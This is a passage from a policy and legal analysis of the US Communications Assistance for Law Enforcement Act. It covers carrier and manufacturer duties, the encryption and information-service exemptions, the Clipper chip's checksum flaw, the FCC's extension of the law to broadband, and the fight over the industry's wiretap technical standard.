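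This is a reasonable answer, though the FBI also had little choice, because the survey had recorded the days on which taps were in place but not the times of calls. The United States Telecom Association (Neel's group, renamed) and MCI still wanted a count of overlapping calls. The association called reserved lines new, while MCI called them outdated. On the other question, the FBI gave carriers a formula for limiting how many of the required intercepts had to be full wiretaps, and Verizon welcomed it. The FBI closed the matter in December 2006, eleven years after its first proposal.

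### What the choice gained and cost

The best argument for requiring a capability instead of a design was the variety of the equipment. Neel told the House subcommittee that the FBI's own plan listed 35 kinds of switch in American networks, 19 of which handled nearly all intercepts. A single design was unlikely to fit them all. The government also wasn't ready to write one, because the GAO had found in 1992 that the FBI had not adequately defined what it needed. A design rule would have required the FBI to know both its own needs and the inner workings of every manufacturer's product. Requiring a capability let Congress act in 1994 and leave the engineering to those who understood the equipment.

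The drawback was that companies had to repeat the engineering many times. According to the Inspector General's office, every combination of carrier and manufacturer needed its own solution, and one carrier put the development time at 18 to 24 months. An FBI official said the standards were deliberately broad and that software developers sometimes misread them as a result. Somebody then had to check whether each product provided the required capability. Carriers wanted the federal government to provide a facility where they could test products before buying them. The FBI saw benefits in testing, but CALEA provided no money for it, and the FBI was unsure whether it could legally take part in tests that used real customers' calls.

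It is unclear how much of CALEA's delay came from requiring a capability instead of a design. The auditors mainly blamed the slow, contested work of writing the standard and the litigation over it. Much of that dispute was over details Congress had left out of the Act. A design rule would have forced the same argument earlier, in Congress or at the FBI, and might have prevented the law from passing.

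Because Congress refused to ban untappable services, mobile carriers could introduce push-to-talk, which lets people use their phones like walkie-talkies, before they had a way to intercept it. In some cases, they could not carry out surveillance. They later installed a solution developed with manufacturers and law enforcement, though the FBI still regarded it as temporary in 2006. A ban would have prevented this gap, but it would also have delayed push-to-talk for every customer until police could listen to the few they had orders for.

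## Choosing who must comply: carriers and equipment makers

A wiretap depends on both the carrier, which runs the network and receives the court order, and the manufacturer, which writes the software inside the switch. Congress put the main duty on carriers and gave manufacturers a looser one. As a result, carriers were responsible for products they did not make and often could not get on time.

### The chain of duties

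Section 103 requires carriers to have the four capabilities. Section 106(a) also requires each carrier to consult its equipment manufacturers "as necessary, in a timely fashion," so that its current and planned equipment will comply. The carrier must do the same with firms that supply support services, meaning products or software for the network's internal signaling and switching. The House Judiciary Committee believed there were more than a hundred of these firms.

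Section 106(b) requires manufacturers and support firms to make the necessary features or modifications available to the carriers that use their equipment "on a reasonably timely basis and at a reasonable charge."

Suppose the police bring a small telephone company a wiretap order that its only switch cannot carry out. The company is responsible for the failure. It can ask the switch's manufacturer for intercept software, which the manufacturer must offer within a reasonable time and at a reasonable price. The manufacturer does not have to turn the software on or deal with the police.

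### Why Congress started with carriers

The committee chose carriers mainly because the police had always served most of their surveillance orders on them. It called the FBI's earlier attempt to cover every provider of electronic communications impractical, and saw no law enforcement need for it. The committee also wanted the duty to fall on the right carrier for each call, so a company that connects a customer to the public network must be able to tap that customer, but a company that only carries the call between two other companies does not have to.

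Carriers were also a sensible choice because only they know which line belongs to which customer, and only they can choose the best point in their networks for the tap. American courts can reach a carrier that serves Americans, but the company that built its switch may be foreign.

The committee wrote that without manufacturers' help carriers "likely could not comply." It expected carriers to get that help through ordinary purchasing, by specifying compliant equipment in their orders. It thought fining a manufacturer would normally be appropriate only if contracts failed, and that fining a carrier would be appropriate if, for example, the carrier had not asked for the features in its contracts.

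### What "reasonable" left open

The committee left the meaning of "reasonable charge" to negotiation between manufacturers and their customers. It did not want the FCC or any other agency to regulate equipment prices, and thought such regulation unnecessary in a competitive market. Neither the Act nor the committee's report defines "reasonably timely".

The committee's argument about competition works best when a carrier is choosing a new switch. Several manufacturers want the sale, so the carrier can insist on intercept software. Once it owns the switch, it may have only one possible supplier for that software, as SBC probably did with Siemens. Carriers already owned thousands of switches in 1994, so much of the early work was on installed equipment, where they had the least bargaining power.

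The Act also gave carriers little help against a slow supplier. The committee described two ways to enforce the law in court. A judge whose surveillance order had failed could act, or the Attorney General could apply for an order. A carrier waiting for late software could use neither, so it had only its contract. Under section 107, a manufacturer could also satisfy section 106 by meeting the industry's published technical standard. Neither section required it to test the product in a customer's network or repair it afterwards.

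### When the carrier is willing but there is no product

A witness quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *1997 Congressional Hearings* (1997) described a bargain in which companies would install reasonably achievable solutions at their own expense "after they become available." The statute was less generous to carriers, because it bound them even when no solution was available to buy, and they had to seek relief from it.

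A carrier could ask the FCC for up to two more years if compliance was not reasonably achievable with the technology available in time. For equipment installed after January 1, 1995, it could also ask the FCC to rule that compliance was not reasonably achievable at all. If the FCC agreed, the Attorney General could either pay the extra cost or let the equipment count as compliant. If the government took a carrier to court instead, the judge had to apply a similar test, but could also order compliance that would have been reasonably achievable "if timely action had been taken." That condition keeps a carrier from ignoring its suppliers for years and then arguing that they have nothing to sell.

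The original timetable made some form of relief almost unavoidable. The industry published its J-Standard in December 1997, ten months before the deadline. One carrier told the Justice Department's Inspector General that developing a solution would take 18 to 24 months. At that pace, a manufacturer that started when the standard appeared would have finished between June and December 1999. Manufacturers that started earlier would have had to guess what the standard would contain. According to RCR Wireless News' *Congress Questions Industry, FBI on Lack of CALEA Progress*, Representative Robert Wexler asked an FBI official how companies could install equipment when manufacturers did not know what the FBI wanted.

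Each manufacturer had its own schedule. *FBI Submits CALEA Report to Congress*, in RCR Wireless News, reports that Lucent's main switch could do everything the FBI had asked for except deliver the voices separately. Siemens planned to add the features over two or more software releases, and some, such as capturing digits dialed after a call connects, would probably not be ready until 2001. A carrier with Siemens switches could do little to speed this up. A newcomer, Bell Emergis, expected to meet the original October deadline with a product that worked through the signaling network switches use to set up calls. Several carriers were willing to try it, so the original manufacturer was not always the only possible supplier.

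The FCC postponed the 1998 deadline because no available technology would let carriers meet even the industry's own standard. By March 2006 it had granted hundreds of further extensions, but it had never ruled that compliance was permanently not reasonably achievable. In 2004 it proposed to reject carriers' petitions that merely cited the lack of a standard or product, and to require carriers to show sustained negotiations with manufacturers and other suppliers.

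The police could not always wait for this process, so the FBI spent more than $40 million developing its own tools for cases where carriers had no solution. The tools mainly helped federal agents, because Justice Department policy discouraged lending surveillance equipment to state and local police, and the FBI feared that local cases would expose how the tools worked. A wireless carrier complained that the tools slowed permanent solutions because carriers and manufacturers could not always examine them to learn what hardware and software the police needed.

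### Flawed products and the question of testing

The complaints about flawed intercept products came from the Inspector General's interviews with ten carrier officials for the 2006 audit. Carriers also said they depended on manufacturers for a new solution every time they offered a new feature or service. The auditors did not verify the carriers' costs or report how many products had failed, so the interviews show the problem existed but not how common it was.

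The carriers that asked for a federal testing facility argued that only the federal government had enough influence to make manufacturers meet the requirements, although the industry had spent years resisting federal control over design. An FBI official thought the bureau was the best judge of whether a product met police needs. But testing every product's effects in every carrier's network would have been an enormous burden, since some carriers bought the same type of equipment from different manufacturers in different parts of the country.

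The FBI doubted that the wiretap statute allowed it to take part in testing. The statute lets a carrier intercept its own customers' communications where that is necessary to provide the service, but it has no similar exemption for police who take part in a test. Most carriers test on their own networks or on test networks loaded with stored data. The FBI paid for some testing as a condition of the software licenses it bought from manufacturers, but it had no general testing program. The Inspector General recommended that the FBI work out with the Justice Department and the industry whether such a program would be legal and feasible.

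How carriers tested manufacturers' software depended on their size. Verizon had staff who tested it extensively, while smaller carriers and cable companies pooled their testing through outside laboratories.

The cable companies made this arrangement work unusually well. CableLabs, their joint research body, published an intercept specification for internet telephone service in 1999, before anyone had decided whether CALEA covered that service. Equipment manufacturers helped write it, and the FBI took part from 2001. At a September 2004 hearing (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Law Enforcement Access to Communication Systems in the Digital Age*, 2004), CableLabs president Richard Green said that the latest version met every request the FBI had made. Equipment testing was to begin in February 2005. CableLabs would refuse to certify products that fell short, and Green thought cable operators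 were unlikely to buy them.

This was close to what the House Judiciary Committee had hoped purchase contracts would achieve. It worked because the buyers acted together and the equipment was new, so manufacturers risked losing future sales. A small telephone company asking for changes to an old switch had neither advantage.

### Hiring a firm to comply

The FCC lets a carrier develop its own solution or buy one from a vendor, such as its equipment manufacturer, or from a trusted third party. For internet services, the third party collects data packets from the carrier's network, extracts what the police are legally entitled to, and sends it to them in a format they can use. It may also review the carrier's compliance and keep the official records of an intercept.

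FCC Commissioner Michael Copps expected these firms to make compliance cheaper, particularly for smaller carriers, according to Urgent Communications' *FCC reaffirms CALEA deadline for broadband providers*. They were still expensive for a company that rarely received wiretap requests. One internet telephone provider told the Inspector General's staff that it would pay a third party about $100,000 to develop a solution, then $14,000 to $15,000 a month, plus $2,000 for each intercept. The first year would therefore cost at least $268,000 before any intercepts, and the internet telephone providers in the audit had not yet received any requests. That figure also excludes the time of the provider's own programmers, who could have been working on new features for customers.

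A carrier that hired a third party to help it comply kept the legal duty. At the 2004 hearing, Marcus Thomas of the FBI compared these third parties to payroll companies, which do the paperwork while "the buck stops with the company that pays the bill." Converge Digest reported that the FCC took the same view in its 2006 order, so a carrier remains responsible for delivering the information on time. This gives the police one company to hold to account, but the carrier may have to answer for mistakes by both the switch manufacturer and the third party.

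### How intercept functions spread abroad

Telephone equipment is made and sold internationally, so an American requirement could affect products sold elsewhere. An FBI official told the Inspector General's staff that the bureau had joined foreign and international standards groups because many manufacturers were not American. These groups included the European Telecommunications Standards Institute and the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes specifications for mobile networks around the world. If such a group adopts an intercept function, manufacturers can build it once and sell it in many countries.

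Private specifications could spread in the same way. Green said that CableLabs' specifications for internet telephony had become worldwide standards, and that other internet telephony groups were considering its intercept specification.

It is hard to tell how much of this spread CALEA caused. Thomas told the 2004 hearing that governments around the world were introducing their own laws requiring network companies to provide interception, so manufacturers would have faced demand for the feature anyway. CALEA did help meet that demand by giving manufacturers selling in the United States a reason to develop the feature.

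Foreign carriers that buy similar equipment could also use the wiretap function without its American safeguards. CALEA requires an employee of a U.S. carrier to activate each tap at a switch, but foreign carriers follow their own countries' rules, which may be weaker.

Manufacturers worried more about competition. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, spoke at the hearing for their trade group, the Telecommunications Industry Association. He argued that the FCC's 2004 proposals would force American companies to get permission before trying new products, while rivals in China and Europe tested theirs at home and dealt with American rules only once they had a success. He cited a Chinese manufacturer that had grown in five years from one-fiftieth the size of Lucent or Nortel to half their size. This growth shows that American firms had a strong competitor,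 but not that wiretap rules had helped it. Baker also said that many manufacturers of cable and internet telephone equipment had voluntarily built in interception, which suggests that the uncertainty and delay of an approval process were more of a burden than the feature itself.

### Carriers or manufacturers

Manufacturers would have been much easier to supervise than carriers. About 1,400 carriers applied for extensions in 2000, and the FCC told the Inspector General's staff that it did not know how many carriers there were, because states license them. The FBI bought intercept software for carriers from a handful of manufacturers that accounted for more than 90 percent of telephone equipment lines in the country. The FBI also told the auditors that it had more success in talks with individual companies than in standards meetings, because companies preferred to keep details of their equipment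 private.

Placing the duty mainly on manufacturers might also have saved some engineering work, since a manufacturer could develop the feature once for each model and spread the cost over all its sales. Manufacturers still had to adapt their solutions to each carrier's network, however, which would have reduced the saving.

But a manufacturer cannot carry out a wiretap. The carrier has to activate the software, train staff and respond to the police when an intercept fails. Police officers described cases in which a switch could perform an intercept but the carrier's technician did not know how to start one. They also complained that carriers had cut off intercepts by upgrading switches in the middle of the night without warning. A law aimed only at manufacturers would not have addressed either problem.

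The case for making carriers responsible is therefore strong, but Congress left the manufacturers' duty too vague. It gave carriers a fixed deadline and required manufacturers only to be "reasonably timely," although carriers could not comply until manufacturers had finished. Congress could have given manufacturers a deadline counted from the publication of a technical standard, and carriers a later one counted from the delivery of a working product.

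## Choosing what to leave out: encryption and information services

CALEA requires carriers to build in wiretapping capability, but section 103(b) exempts information services, private networks, the links between carriers, and most encryption. The same section bars law enforcement from dictating designs. Owners of exempt services must still help with court-ordered taps but don't have to prepare for them in advance.

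### What each exemption covers

An information service lets customers store, process, retrieve or otherwise handle information "via telecommunications." The definition includes electronic publishing, services that let customers file and retrieve stored information, and software for exchanging messages between computers. The House Judiciary Committee named Lotus Notes and Microsoft Exchange as examples and wrote that it wanted the definition to cover future software too. Companies are exempt only "insofar as" they provide such a service, so a telephone company that also sells e-mail is still a carrier for its calls. The mandate covers call forwarding and speed dialing. Voice mail is partly covered, because the carrier must be able to intercept a call on its way to the mailbox but has no such duty for the stored message.

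The private network exemption covers equipment and services that support communications on networks closed to the public. The U.S. Congress' *H.R. 4922*, the bill as introduced in August 1994, limited it to services whose "sole purpose" was to connect private networks or carriers. The final Act kept that condition for carriers and dropped it for private networks. Banks benefited most obviously. The committee exempted cash machine networks, card payment systems and bank wires even when they ran over a telephone company's lines, since police rarely tapped them and could already get the financial records under the banking laws. It also saw "good reasons for keeping them as closed as possible," one of the few places where its report acknowledged that an access feature might weaken a network's security.

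The interconnection exemption covers facilities that do nothing except join one carrier to another, such as long-distance lines.

CALEA does not require a carrier to decrypt a message that a customer has encrypted, or to ensure that the government can, unless the carrier both provided the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt the message. The committee added that a carrier could offer encryption without keeping any means of decrypting it, and that the bill was not a step toward restricting encryption.

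### Five communications and what the police would get

A mobile company encrypts calls on the radio link between the phone and the tower. It supplies the encryption and holds the keys, so it must be able to give the police a conversation they can understand.

Suppose the same company also sells another service that creates the keys on the two callers' phones and never sends them to the company. The company supplied this encryption too, but it can't decrypt the call. It must still isolate the call, and the police get an unintelligible recording. A carrier can therefore avoid the duty to decrypt by designing its service so that it never holds the keys, and the committee knowingly left that choice open.

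WhatsApp, which encrypts messages between users' phones, falls outside the mandate. Hurwitz (2017), in the law review article *EncryptionCongress mod (Apple + CALEA)*, classes it and similar apps as information services, although many people use them as a substitute for the telephone. The suspect's mobile or broadband company must still be able to isolate the data passing to and from the phone. But the company did not supply the encryption, so it hands over data that investigators cannot read, along with whatever the traffic reveals about when and where the phone connected.

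CALEA covers e-mail only in part. The company that carries a message to the mail provider must be able to intercept it on the way, but the mail provider does not have to design its mailbox storage for police access. Congress expected this to work well because in 1994 messages usually traveled unencrypted over telephone lines. Mail providers now normally encrypt that connection, so investigators generally have to go to the provider with a warrant or court order.

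An office with its own switchboard is exempt, and its telephone company can tap only the lines that connect the office to the outside world, which carry everybody's calls. Police investigating one employee might have to listen to the rest of the staff's calls, which conflicts with the rule that they record as little unrelated conversation as possible. The committee told judges to examine requests for such taps very carefully. Here the exemption may protect bystanders' privacy less than a mandate would have.

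### The Clipper chip

Congress left encryption alone in 1994. Hurwitz traces the decision to separate encryption from wiretap access to opposition to early drafts that covered both. The FBI agreed to the separation, partly because the administration expected a chip of its own design to handle encryption.

Matt Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when the Clipper chip was developed, recounts its history in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011). In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone with the same device. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, hurriedly designed Clipper as an alternative. The government announced the chip in April 1993, and AT&T recalled the original model and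 replaced its encryption with Clipper. The government promised to buy a significant number of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each.

Clipper was legally voluntary, but export rules pressured companies to adopt it. The rules classed encryption as a munition, so a company whose encryption was too strong for the government to break could not expect a license to sell its product abroad. Products with Clipper could be exported freely.

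Each chip had its own permanent key, and the government kept a copy in two halves at two agencies. When two phones connected, they agreed on a temporary key for that call. Neither chip would decrypt anything until it received a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block contained the sending chip's serial number (32 bits), the temporary key encrypted with that chip's permanent key (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits), a number calculated from the other data to show that the block was genuine. Another key, common to all the chips, encrypted the whole block.

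Police who tapped the call would record the block along with the conversation. They would decrypt the block with the common key, read the serial number, and ask the two agencies for their halves of that chip's permanent key. They could then combine the halves to recover the temporary key and decrypt the conversation.

Blaze asked how the chip stopped people from using its strong encryption while withholding a usable block. The NSA had given him a plug-in card with a related chip that he could control from a computer. He found that the receiving chip could check only the block's 16-bit checksum, not the serial number or the encrypted key, because it didn't have the other chip's permanent key. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so someone could feed made-up blocks into a chip until it accepted one, after about that many tries. The chip at the other end would accept that block too,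 but the police couldn't use it. Blaze considered that number of tries a very low barrier even in 1993.

The flaw in the Clipper chip let a user keep the government's strong encryption while shutting the government out, which defeated the chip's purpose. Blaze circulated his paper in April 1994, and a copy soon reached the *New York Times*. The House committee approved CALEA that September, so the flaw was already public when Congress set encryption aside.

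A longer checksum would not have fixed Clipper's other weaknesses. Critics asked why criminals would buy a phone the government had announced it could decrypt, why manufacturers would pay for a special chip when software could soon do the job, and why anyone should trust a secret NSA cipher. Only AT&T ever released a full product based on the system. By 1998 the government had abandoned Clipper, and the NSA published the cipher.

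CALEA and Clipper had the same aim, but Congress made CALEA compulsory and left the design to industry, while the government specified Clipper's design in detail and left its use voluntary. Buyers had little reason to want Clipper. Its failure doesn't prove that a compulsory version would have failed too, but Blaze's objection about criminals would still have applied to anyone who could get encryption software elsewhere.

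### How broadband came under the mandate

Congress let the FCC extend the mandate. Under section 102(8)(B)(ii), known as the substantial replacement provision, the FCC can treat a company as a carrier if the company provides switching or transmission, its service is "a replacement for a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service," and covering it is in the public interest.

The FCC had never used this power before March 2004, when the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked it to extend CALEA to broadband and internet calling. Its 1999 definition of a carrier left out internet service providers, which the Congressional Research Service described as explicitly excluded by the statute. The House committee had also listed internet providers among the exempt services and written that the bill did not "require reengineering of the Internet."

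The FCC reached its new position in *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005). It reasoned from how people went online in 1994, when a customer's computer dialed an internet provider over an ordinary telephone line. CALEA exempted the internet provider but covered the telephone company that carried the call. A broadband company does both jobs, so if its whole service were exempt, the part that CALEA used to cover would have escaped the mandate merely because the customer had changed technology. The FCC therefore applied the mandate to switching and transmission and left out e-mail storage, web hosting and the lookup of internet addresses.

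Opponents argued that "substantial portion" meant a service had to be in wide use before the FCC could act. The House committee had described the power in roughly that way, as covering a company that replaced local telephone service for "a substantial portion of the public within a state." The final Act does not include that reference to the public. The FCC read it as asking whether a service replaced a significant function of an individual customer's telephone service, and it counted dial-up internet access as such a function. That reading fits the enacted words, but it sets a much easier test to meet than the one the committee described.

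In considering the public interest, the FCC reasoned that covering all broadband companies alike would not distort competition, and that criminals would otherwise move to the less regulated networks. It also noted that companies had kept building broadband networks in the year since it proposed the rule. This was weak evidence that the mandate would do no harm, because no company had to comply with it yet.

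For internet telephony, the FCC covered services that let customers both receive calls from the ordinary telephone network and make calls to it. It had first proposed to cover "managed" services, but dropped the idea because nobody could administer the distinction. A covered provider must be able to tap all its customers' calls, including those that never touch the telephone network. Whether CALEA covers a call between two laptops therefore depends on whether the provider also offers calls to and from ordinary telephones.

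The FCC wanted both the broadband company and the calling service to comply, since the broadband company probably could not see details such as a forwarded call or a number stored for speed dialing. It excluded hotels, cafés and other businesses that buy internet access for their customers. It gave companies 18 months to comply but had not yet decided exactly what the four capabilities meant on a broadband network.

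### The appeals court ruling of 2006

Universities, led by the American Council on Education, went to court with companies and civil liberties organizations. Their argument looked very strong. In 2002 the FCC had ruled that cable broadband was purely an information service under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which regulates the industry's business, and the Supreme Court had upheld that ruling in 2005. CALEA defines an information service in almost the same words as that act.

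The challengers lost 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit's *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). Judge David Sentelle wrote for the majority that CALEA and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 differ in structure and purpose. The 1996 Act excludes information services entirely, while CALEA excludes a company only "insofar as" it provides them, and the 1996 Act has no equivalent of CALEA's substantial replacement provision. CALEA could therefore cover part of a single service.

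The standard of review mattered as much as the argument. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even if they thought another reading was better. The majority therefore needed to find only that the FCC's interpretation was reasonable. The Court abandoned that rule in 2024 but left earlier rulings based on it in place. An agency that tried a similar extension today would probably have to persuade the judges that its reading was the best one.

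Judge Harry Edwards (not Don Edwards, the bill's House sponsor) dissented. He wrote that the FCC "apparently forgot to read the words of the statute." An information service is by definition one that reaches customers "via telecommunications," so the transmission is part of what Congress exempted. If the FCC separates out the transmission to regulate it, Edwards argued, what remains no longer fits the definition, and the exemption covers nothing. He thought the FCC could cover internet telephony, which does the same job as a telephone, but that only Congress could add broadband.

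Edwards had good grounds for calling the FCC inconsistent, since in 2002 it had called the transmission "part and parcel" of cable internet service. But his claim that the exemption was now empty was overstated in practice, because the FCC's broadband ruling reached only companies that own the lines or other transmission facilities. Webmail companies that use other people's lines remained exempt, as did the makers of messaging software. The best evidence for the FCC's position is the House committee's report, which describes the transmission of an e-mail as covered and its storage as exempt.

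Leahy, CALEA's sponsor in the Senate, said the ruling was contrary to what Congress intended. In CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*, he objected to stretching a law for "the telephone system of 1994 to cover the Internet of 2006." A sponsor's recollection twelve years later is weaker evidence of what Congress meant than the words it enacted. Freeh had expected Congress to revisit the exemptions if they caused trouble. Instead, the executive branch asked an agency to change their scope, and Congress never voted on the change.

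The private network exemption fared better. The FCC had written in a footnote that companies providing the facilities that "support" a private network's connection to the internet must comply. Universities feared that the word would let the FCC regulate whole campus networks. The D.C. Circuit refused to rule on what the FCC might do later, but noted that the order, like the Act, excluded private networks. The law firm K&L Gates advised in 2006 that the court might reject any later attempt to cover the routers connecting private networks to the internet, which mattered to businesses as well as universities.

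### Why apps stayed outside

The FCC had no power over messaging apps that never connect to the telephone network, so covering them required a new law. In 2010 Obama administration officials planned a bill to require all communications services, including encrypted e-mail and social networks, to be able to carry out wiretaps, but the administration never sent it to Congress. In October 2014 FBI director James Comey publicly urged Congress to update CALEA, but a year later he told senators that the administration would not seek legislation for the time being. In 2016 Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein released, but never formally introduced, a draft bill that would have required companies to produce readable data when a court ordered it.

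That draft followed the FBI's attempt to make Apple help unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. Apple argued that Congress had already decided in CALEA not to impose such a duty. Hurwitz calls this reading "unequivocally wrong," because CALEA concerns messages passing through a carrier's network and has little to do with data stored on a customer's phone.

Hurwitz attributes the long inaction to the fact that both sides could accept the arrangement of the 1990s. Companies were free to offer strong encryption, but few customers used it, so the government could still get a great deal of stored data and records of who had contacted whom. That arrangement ended after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed the agency's mass collection of such records in 2013, and Apple and others began encrypting by default. One side then wanted guaranteed government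 access and the other wanted complete freedom to encrypt, and neither had much reason to compromise.

Hurwitz suggests three intermediate measures. Companies could be required to keep certain records unencrypted, or to publish technical information about how their encryption works. Services above a certain size could be required either to give up strong end-to-end encryption or to keep a way to disclose readable messages. This last measure would in effect be a CALEA for apps, and opponents of the earlier proposals seem to have little reason to accept it.

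Extending the mandate to encrypted apps also posed an engineering obstacle that the FCC did not face in 2005. Congress had assumed that every call entered and left the network through a small number of switches, where a carrier could copy it. Broadband companies still have points where they can copy traffic. The maker of an end-to-end encrypted app may have servers that relay every message, but it cannot read the messages there. To comply, it would have to change the encryption for all its users or alter the software on the suspect's phone. Critics of such proposals argue that either method would create a weakness others could exploit.

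Some of the government's advice later supported the critics. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers had broken into several American telephone companies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. The FBI was more guarded and recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, its term for encryption that lets a provider give readable messages to a court. Under a mandate like the one proposed in 2010, the apps that the cybersecurity agency recommended might not have been available with end-to-end encryption.

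### Whether the exemptions saved the mandate or emptied it

The evidence that the exemptions made CALEA possible is that Congress never acted on the FBI's sweeping 1992 draft, while the narrower 1994 bill won the EFF's cooperation. This doesn't show that every exemption was necessary. The telephone companies wanted online services covered, so some of the opposition came from computer companies and privacy groups that a different bargain might have satisfied. But nobody in 1994 offered such a bargain, and a bill that covered e-mail or restricted encryption would probably have failed.

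The argument that these exclusions made CALEA's mandate ineffective rests on how people communicated afterwards. Services that combined carrying messages with providing information, which Congress had treated as exceptions, became the normal way to communicate. A suspect can now avoid the mandate by installing a free app. Neel warned of something like this in 1994, and he was largely right.

The exemptions weakened CALEA's mandate but did not empty it. Carriers must still be able to tap ordinary calls and text messages, and broadband companies must be able to isolate a suspect's traffic. Most surveillance orders are for numbers rather than conversations, and Hurwitz points out that the encryption exemption covers only the communications themselves and does not mention call-identifying information. The exemptions limit the police most when they want to know what people said.

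Without the exemptions, Congress would probably have passed no law in 1994. Critics who blame the exemptions for that loss are usually comparing CALEA with a law that covered apps. A better criticism is that Congress let the FCC extend CALEA to services that replaced the telephone but set no date for reconsidering the encryption exemption, which it had adopted partly because it expected Clipper to work.

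## Writing the technical standard

For the services CALEA covered, someone had to turn the four capabilities into message formats, delivery times and lists of data. Congress let the industry that would have to build the equipment try first. The industry took just over three years to publish a standard, and the government, telephone companies and privacy groups then fought over it for more than four years.

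### Who writes the standard and who can object

Section 107 of the Act, now in Title 47 of the U.S. Code, requires the Attorney General to consult the industry's standards organizations, representatives of telephone users and state utility commissions, but the standards organization decides what goes into the standard. Any carrier or manufacturer that meets a publicly available standard of this kind counts as complying with CALEA, a rule known as the safe harbor. A carrier that worked from the Act alone would have to guess how a court would interpret phrases such as "reasonably available," and could be fined if it guessed wrong.

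The standard is voluntary. A carrier may provide the four capabilities in some other way, though it then has no automatic protection. In a 1998 order, excerpted in 3GPP's *Summary of CALEA Requirements* (2002), the FCC objected to making carriers promise to build to the standard in return for a delay in enforcement. It thought such promises might go beyond what Congress intended and take away the technical flexibility the Act was meant to preserve.

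A government agency "or any other person" can ask the FCC to write the rules if the industry publishes no standard or if they think the standard is deficient. The FCC's rules must provide the four capabilities by cost-effective methods, protect the privacy of communications that the police have no authority to intercept, and minimize the cost to residential customers. They must also encourage new technology and give carriers reasonable time to comply.

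The FBI had no veto over the standard, but it could complain to the FCC, as could a privacy group. Section 107 sets no deadline for the industry to publish a standard or for the FCC to rule on a complaint.

### The FBI's list and the industry's standard

In June 1996, twenty months after CALEA became law, the FBI issued its Electronic Surveillance Interface document, which described the capabilities it wanted. After long negotiations with the FBI, the Telecommunications Industry Association published the J-Standard in December 1997, jointly with a committee sponsored by another industry group. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the standard included many of the FBI's requests but left out several that law enforcement considered necessary.

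Much of the disagreement was over the definition of call-identifying information, which has to show a communication's origin, direction, destination or termination. The J-Standard treated all four as telephone numbers. The origin was the caller's number, the destination was the number called, the direction was the number to or from which the network redirected a call, and the termination was the number that finally answered. On that reading, a carrier did not have to tell the police that a suspect had heard a busy signal or put somebody on hold.

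The definition also affected the disputed digits that a caller keys in after a call connects. Suppose a suspect dials a long-distance company's toll-free number and, once connected, keys in the number of the person he wants to reach. The suspect's local carrier has finished routing the call once the long-distance company answers, so the remaining tones pass through the local carrier's network as sound, just as speech does. Under the J-Standard, police with a full wiretap order would receive that sound and could decode the tones themselves. Police with just a pen register order would learn only the toll-free number.

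Privacy groups thought the J-Standard gave the police too much in two other respects. It required mobile carriers to report which antenna tower a phone was using at the start and end of a call. It also let carriers deliver data packets with their contents when the police might be entitled only to the addresses.

### The punch list

In March 1998 the Justice Department and the FBI asked the FCC to add nine capabilities, which became known as the punch list, to the J-Standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology asked the FCC to remove tower locations and packet data from the standard. The Telecommunications Industry Association filed its own petition on April 2, as the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General recounts. It asked the FCC to settle the dispute quickly, suspend enforcement in the meantime, allow at least 24 months to carry out the decision, and return any further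 drafting to the association's subcommittee.

The FCC considered only the 11 disputed items in the standard. According to the Federal Register (1999), it tentatively accepted the tower locations and five of the nine punch-list items, including the digits dialed after a call connects. In its final order that August, the FCC (1999) accepted six of the nine punch-list items.

| Punch-list item | What the police would receive | FCC, 1999 | Appeals court, 2000 | FCC, 2002 |
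|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference call content | What everyone on the suspect's conference call says, even while the suspect has the call on hold | Adopted in part | Not challenged | Kept |
| Party hold, join and drop | Notice when someone joins a call, leaves it or goes on hold | Adopted | Sent back | Restored |
| Subject-initiated signaling | Notice when the suspect uses a feature such as call forwarding or call waiting | Adopted | Sent back | Restored |
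| In-band and out-of-band signaling | Notice of signals the network sends the suspect, such as ringing, a busy tone or a message light | Adopted | Sent back | Restored |
| Timing information | Prompt, time-stamped call data that the police can match to the conversation | Adopted in part | Not challenged | Kept |
| Surveillance status | A message showing whether the tap is working | Refused | Not challenged | Not reconsidered |
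| Continuity check tone | A tone showing that the line to the police is working | Refused | Not challenged | Not reconsidered |
| Feature status | Notice when the customer adds or drops calling services, changes number or disconnects | Refused | Not challenged | Not reconsidered |
| Dialed digit extraction | Digits the suspect keys in after a call connects | Adopted | Sent back | Restored, with an off switch |

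The FCC rejected the surveillance status message, the continuity tone and the feature status message because the Act requires a carrier to be able to carry out a tap but not to prove continually that the tap is working. A carrier could give the police the same information in a less technical way.

The FBI wanted call data within three seconds 99 percent of the time, with time stamps accurate to a tenth of a second. The industry offered to deliver it within eight seconds 95 percent of the time, with time stamps accurate to a fifth of a second. The FCC adopted the industry's figures but started the clock where the FBI wanted, when the data reached the point in the network where the carrier intercepts it. The industry's starting point could have come well after that. The FCC also let the police keep listening to a conference call while the suspect had it on hold, but not after the suspect hung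 up.

The FCC required carriers to provide all dialed digits, although it acknowledged that nobody could separate the digits that route a call from those that convey information. It also expressed concern that police might obtain bank account numbers with only a pen register order. Dialed digits were the most expensive item on the list. Five manufacturers expected to earn $414 million from the six items the FCC adopted, including $121 million from dialed digits.

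### Why the appeals court sent four items back

The United States Telecom Association, the cellular industry's association and the Center for Democracy and Technology challenged the order in the D.C. Circuit. The EFF and EPIC, which had disagreed several years earlier about whether to bargain over CALEA, filed a separate challenge with the ACLU. The challengers contested the order's provisions on tower locations, packet data and four punch-list items. The Telecommunications Industry Association, another trade group and two carriers joined the case mainly to oppose the requirement on dialed digits.

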